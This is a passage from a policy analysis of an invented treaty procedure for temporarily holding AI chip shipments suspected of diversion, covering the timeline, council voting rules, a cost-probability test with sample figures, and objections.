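| 1 | The executive head orders a ten-day hold on the remaining 5,000 chips and notifies both states and the council. All other members get a short confidential summary |
| 2 | The company hears the reasons and can reply |
| 4 | The importing state reports what its inspectors and customs officers have found |
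| 6 | The council receives the full file, including the best evidence against diversion |
| 10 | The council votes |
| 11 | The hold expires, unless the council has confirmed it for 30 more days |
| 41 | A confirmed hold expires, unless the council renews it once, on new evidence |
| 71 | A renewed hold expires, unless the plenary organ extends it |
| Within 30 days of the end | The executive head reports to the plenary |

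The company may have a good explanation. If inspectors find all 1,500 chips still in their crates because the building's power supply is late, the executive head must lift the hold the same day. The third batch then leaves a day or two behind schedule.

In the version where the company is guilty, customs officers find that a freight agent sent dozens of heavy crates labelled as used office equipment abroad from the company's address. The importing state has supplied evidence that the location check could not provide. The missing chips are probably gone, but the seller still has the third and fourth batches.

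The executive head cannot order a second hold on the same evidence, whereas the ISIA draft treaty would apparently allow this. The council can narrow, shorten or end the hold at any time, so it controls the decision as Sarooshi's reading of *Meroni* requires. Its members have four days to review the file, twice as long as IMF directors had for Greece. The plenary can end a hold by electronic vote without waiting for its annual meeting.

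### Measures that are easier or harder to undo

The executive head can act alone here only because a short hold is fairly easy to undo. Harsher measures need more people to agree.

| Measure, mildest first | What happens if it was a mistake | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the company and the importing state to explain | Little harm | Executive head |
| Hold the next delivery | The seller delivers late, and the buyer cannot recover the lost time | Executive head, then council |
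| Slow down or switch off chips already delivered | The operator restarts them but may have lost work and customers | Council |
| Send in foreign inspectors | They cannot forget what they saw | Council and importing state |
| Blacklist the company publicly | Customers and lenders may not come back | Council, with a right of appeal |
| Seize and sell the chips | Only money can make up for it | A court |

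The order of the middle rows is debatable. A company with military customers might rather have its chips switched off for a week than admit foreign inspectors. But whoever controls a remote switch could misuse it or lose control of it to hackers. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that when Nvidia developed its location software, China's cybersecurity regulator asked whether such features could serve as back doors for the United States, which Nvidia denied. That concern would be much harder to dismiss if the chips could also be switched off remotely.

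### Who could stop a hold

The invented council has eight supplier states, twelve importing states and four others. A majority of all 24 members is 13, so it takes 13 votes to continue a hold under an approval rule or to end one under a blocking rule.

| For | Against | Abstain | Approval rule | Blocking rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 6 | 5 | Continues | Continues |
| 12 | 5 | 7 | Ends | Continues |
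| 8 | 12 | 4 | Ends | Continues |
| 8 | 13 | 3 | Ends | Ends |

In the third row, every supplier state supports the hold and every importing state opposes it. Under the blocking rule the hold still goes on, because the importing states are one vote short of stopping it. The next table shows which groups could stop a hold on their own.

| Rule | 8 supplier states | 12 importing states | 4 other states |
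|---|---|---|---|
| 13 votes to confirm | No | Yes | No |
| 16 votes to confirm | No | Yes | No |
| 13 votes to stop | No | No | No |
| 5 supplier and 7 importing states to confirm | Yes | Yes | No |

No single state can stop a hold under any of these rules. Under the last rule, however, four supplier states or six importing states can stop one, so a fairly small group could protect a friendly company.

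The illustration uses both kinds of majority rule in turn. The hold stands for the first ten days unless 13 members vote to end it, and continues after that only if 13 vote to extend it. If the council is divided or slow, the hold therefore ends after ten days. The test-ban treaty uses the two rules in the opposite order.

Thirteen votes is also the lowest threshold for confirmation that guarantees importing states a part in the decision. The supplier states and the four others have 12 votes between them, so they need at least one importing state to vote with them.

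The two states directly concerned should not vote. If both sit on the council, 22 members remain, and ten of them can prevent confirmation by voting against it or abstaining. The other eleven importing states could then stop a hold even if one of them voted to confirm it.

### When a hold is worth its cost

A simple test can guide the decision. Let *p* be the probability that the company is diverting chips, *L* the harm that a hold would prevent if it is, and *C* the harm that a hold would cause if it is not. A hold makes sense if *p* × *L* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently, if *p* exceeds *C* / (*C* + *L*).

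These sample numbers show how the test works. If each chip earns $4 an hour, 5,000 idle chips lose $4.8 million in ten days, so *C* is about $5 million. Thirty more days would cost more than three times as much because customers start to leave, and we assume a figure of $30 million. If diverting the 5,000 chips would do $90 million of harm and a hold has an even chance of preventing it, *L* is $45 million. The ten-day hold makes sense if *p* is above 10%, and the extension if it is above 40%.

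A location alarm alone may not show that diversion is likely. If 20 of 1,000 consignments involve diversion, a check that flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest produces 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones. Only about 16% of the flagged consignments would involve diversion.

Suppose suspicious customs records turn up in half the guilty cases and 5% of the innocent ones. Then 9 guilty cases and about 5 innocent ones remain among the flagged consignments, so *p* rises to about 65%.

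| Decision | *p* | *p* × *L* | (1 − *p*) × *C* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-day hold on the location alarm | 16% | $7.2m | $4.2m | Hold |
| 30 more days on the same alarm | 16% | $7.2m | $25.2m | Release |
| 30 more days with the customs record | 65% | $29.3m | $10.5m | Hold |

With these numbers, an alarm justifies only a short hold. The evidence needed to justify a long one comes from the importing state.

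The test is weakest on *L*, because nobody can put a reliable price on a rival's military progress. A government that multiplied *L* by ten would need a probability of only about 6% to justify the extension, so it could hold almost any flagged shipment for weeks. The members could limit this by agreeing on a harm figure per chip before any particular company is under suspicion.

The test also adds together gains and losses that fall on different countries. The supplier state gets most of the security benefit, while a company in the importing state bears the loss when a hold is mistaken. The treaty could require a state that asks for a hold to compensate the buyer if the suspicion proves wrong. That state would then have to weigh *C* as well as *L*.

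### Objections

A supplier state can already stop chips on its own, so it may see no point in asking a council unless it gets something in return. The most obvious benefits are information and local enforcement, such as Singapore's raids and Malaysia's advice to data centres in the Megaspeed case. A supplier state could promise to submit its own holds to the council within ten days in exchange for regular help of this kind. Nothing could force it to keep that promise, and the most powerful supplier has the least need to make it.

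Importing states might also insist that limits on data-centre customers apply equally in supplier states, which the United States has not offered. ChinaTalk points out that US rules on foreign data centres could simply move Chinese customers from Johor to the suburbs of Washington.

An importing state might also protect its own companies, especially if a data centre has brought investment and jobs. Under the invented procedure, such a state cannot end the hold by staying silent, and it cannot vote, but its inspectors could still lie. The council could ask a third state to repeat the count, although that would take longer than four days. The twelve importing states could also vote together to free a guilty company, but they would risk driving the supplier state back to acting alone.

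Importing states have their own reasons to distrust inspections. According to Fudan University's analysis, the withdrawn US draft would have forced companies to reveal their customers and business models under a "one-way transparency requirement", and would have turned data centres abroad into something like US enclaves. The invented procedure partly addresses these objections by having the importing state's own officials carry out the first check. It would address them more fully if that state also received the location data.

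Some evidence supports the worry about tip-offs. C4ADS found that one Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million worth of chips in a single day in March 2025, probably because it expected the tighter US controls of the following month. In the illustration, the hold takes effect before anyone outside the secretariat hears of it, so a leak cannot release the chips still with the seller, but it could prompt the company to move the 5,000 it already has. The importing state therefore hears a day before the company does, so its customs officers can watch the ports in the meantime. If officials in the importing state are the likely source of a leak, the day's notice may instead give the company time to move its chips.

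Finally, short holds could add up to a ban. An executive head who found a new reason every ten days could keep a company without chips all year. Limiting the number of holds would help, for example to one per buyer every six months without council approval. The 71-day limit and the requirement for new evidence also put the burden on those who want to continue a hold, unlike the open-ended UN embargo on Iraq. These limits bind only the council, though. A supplier state that wanted a permanent ban could let the hold expire and leave the company's licence application unanswered.
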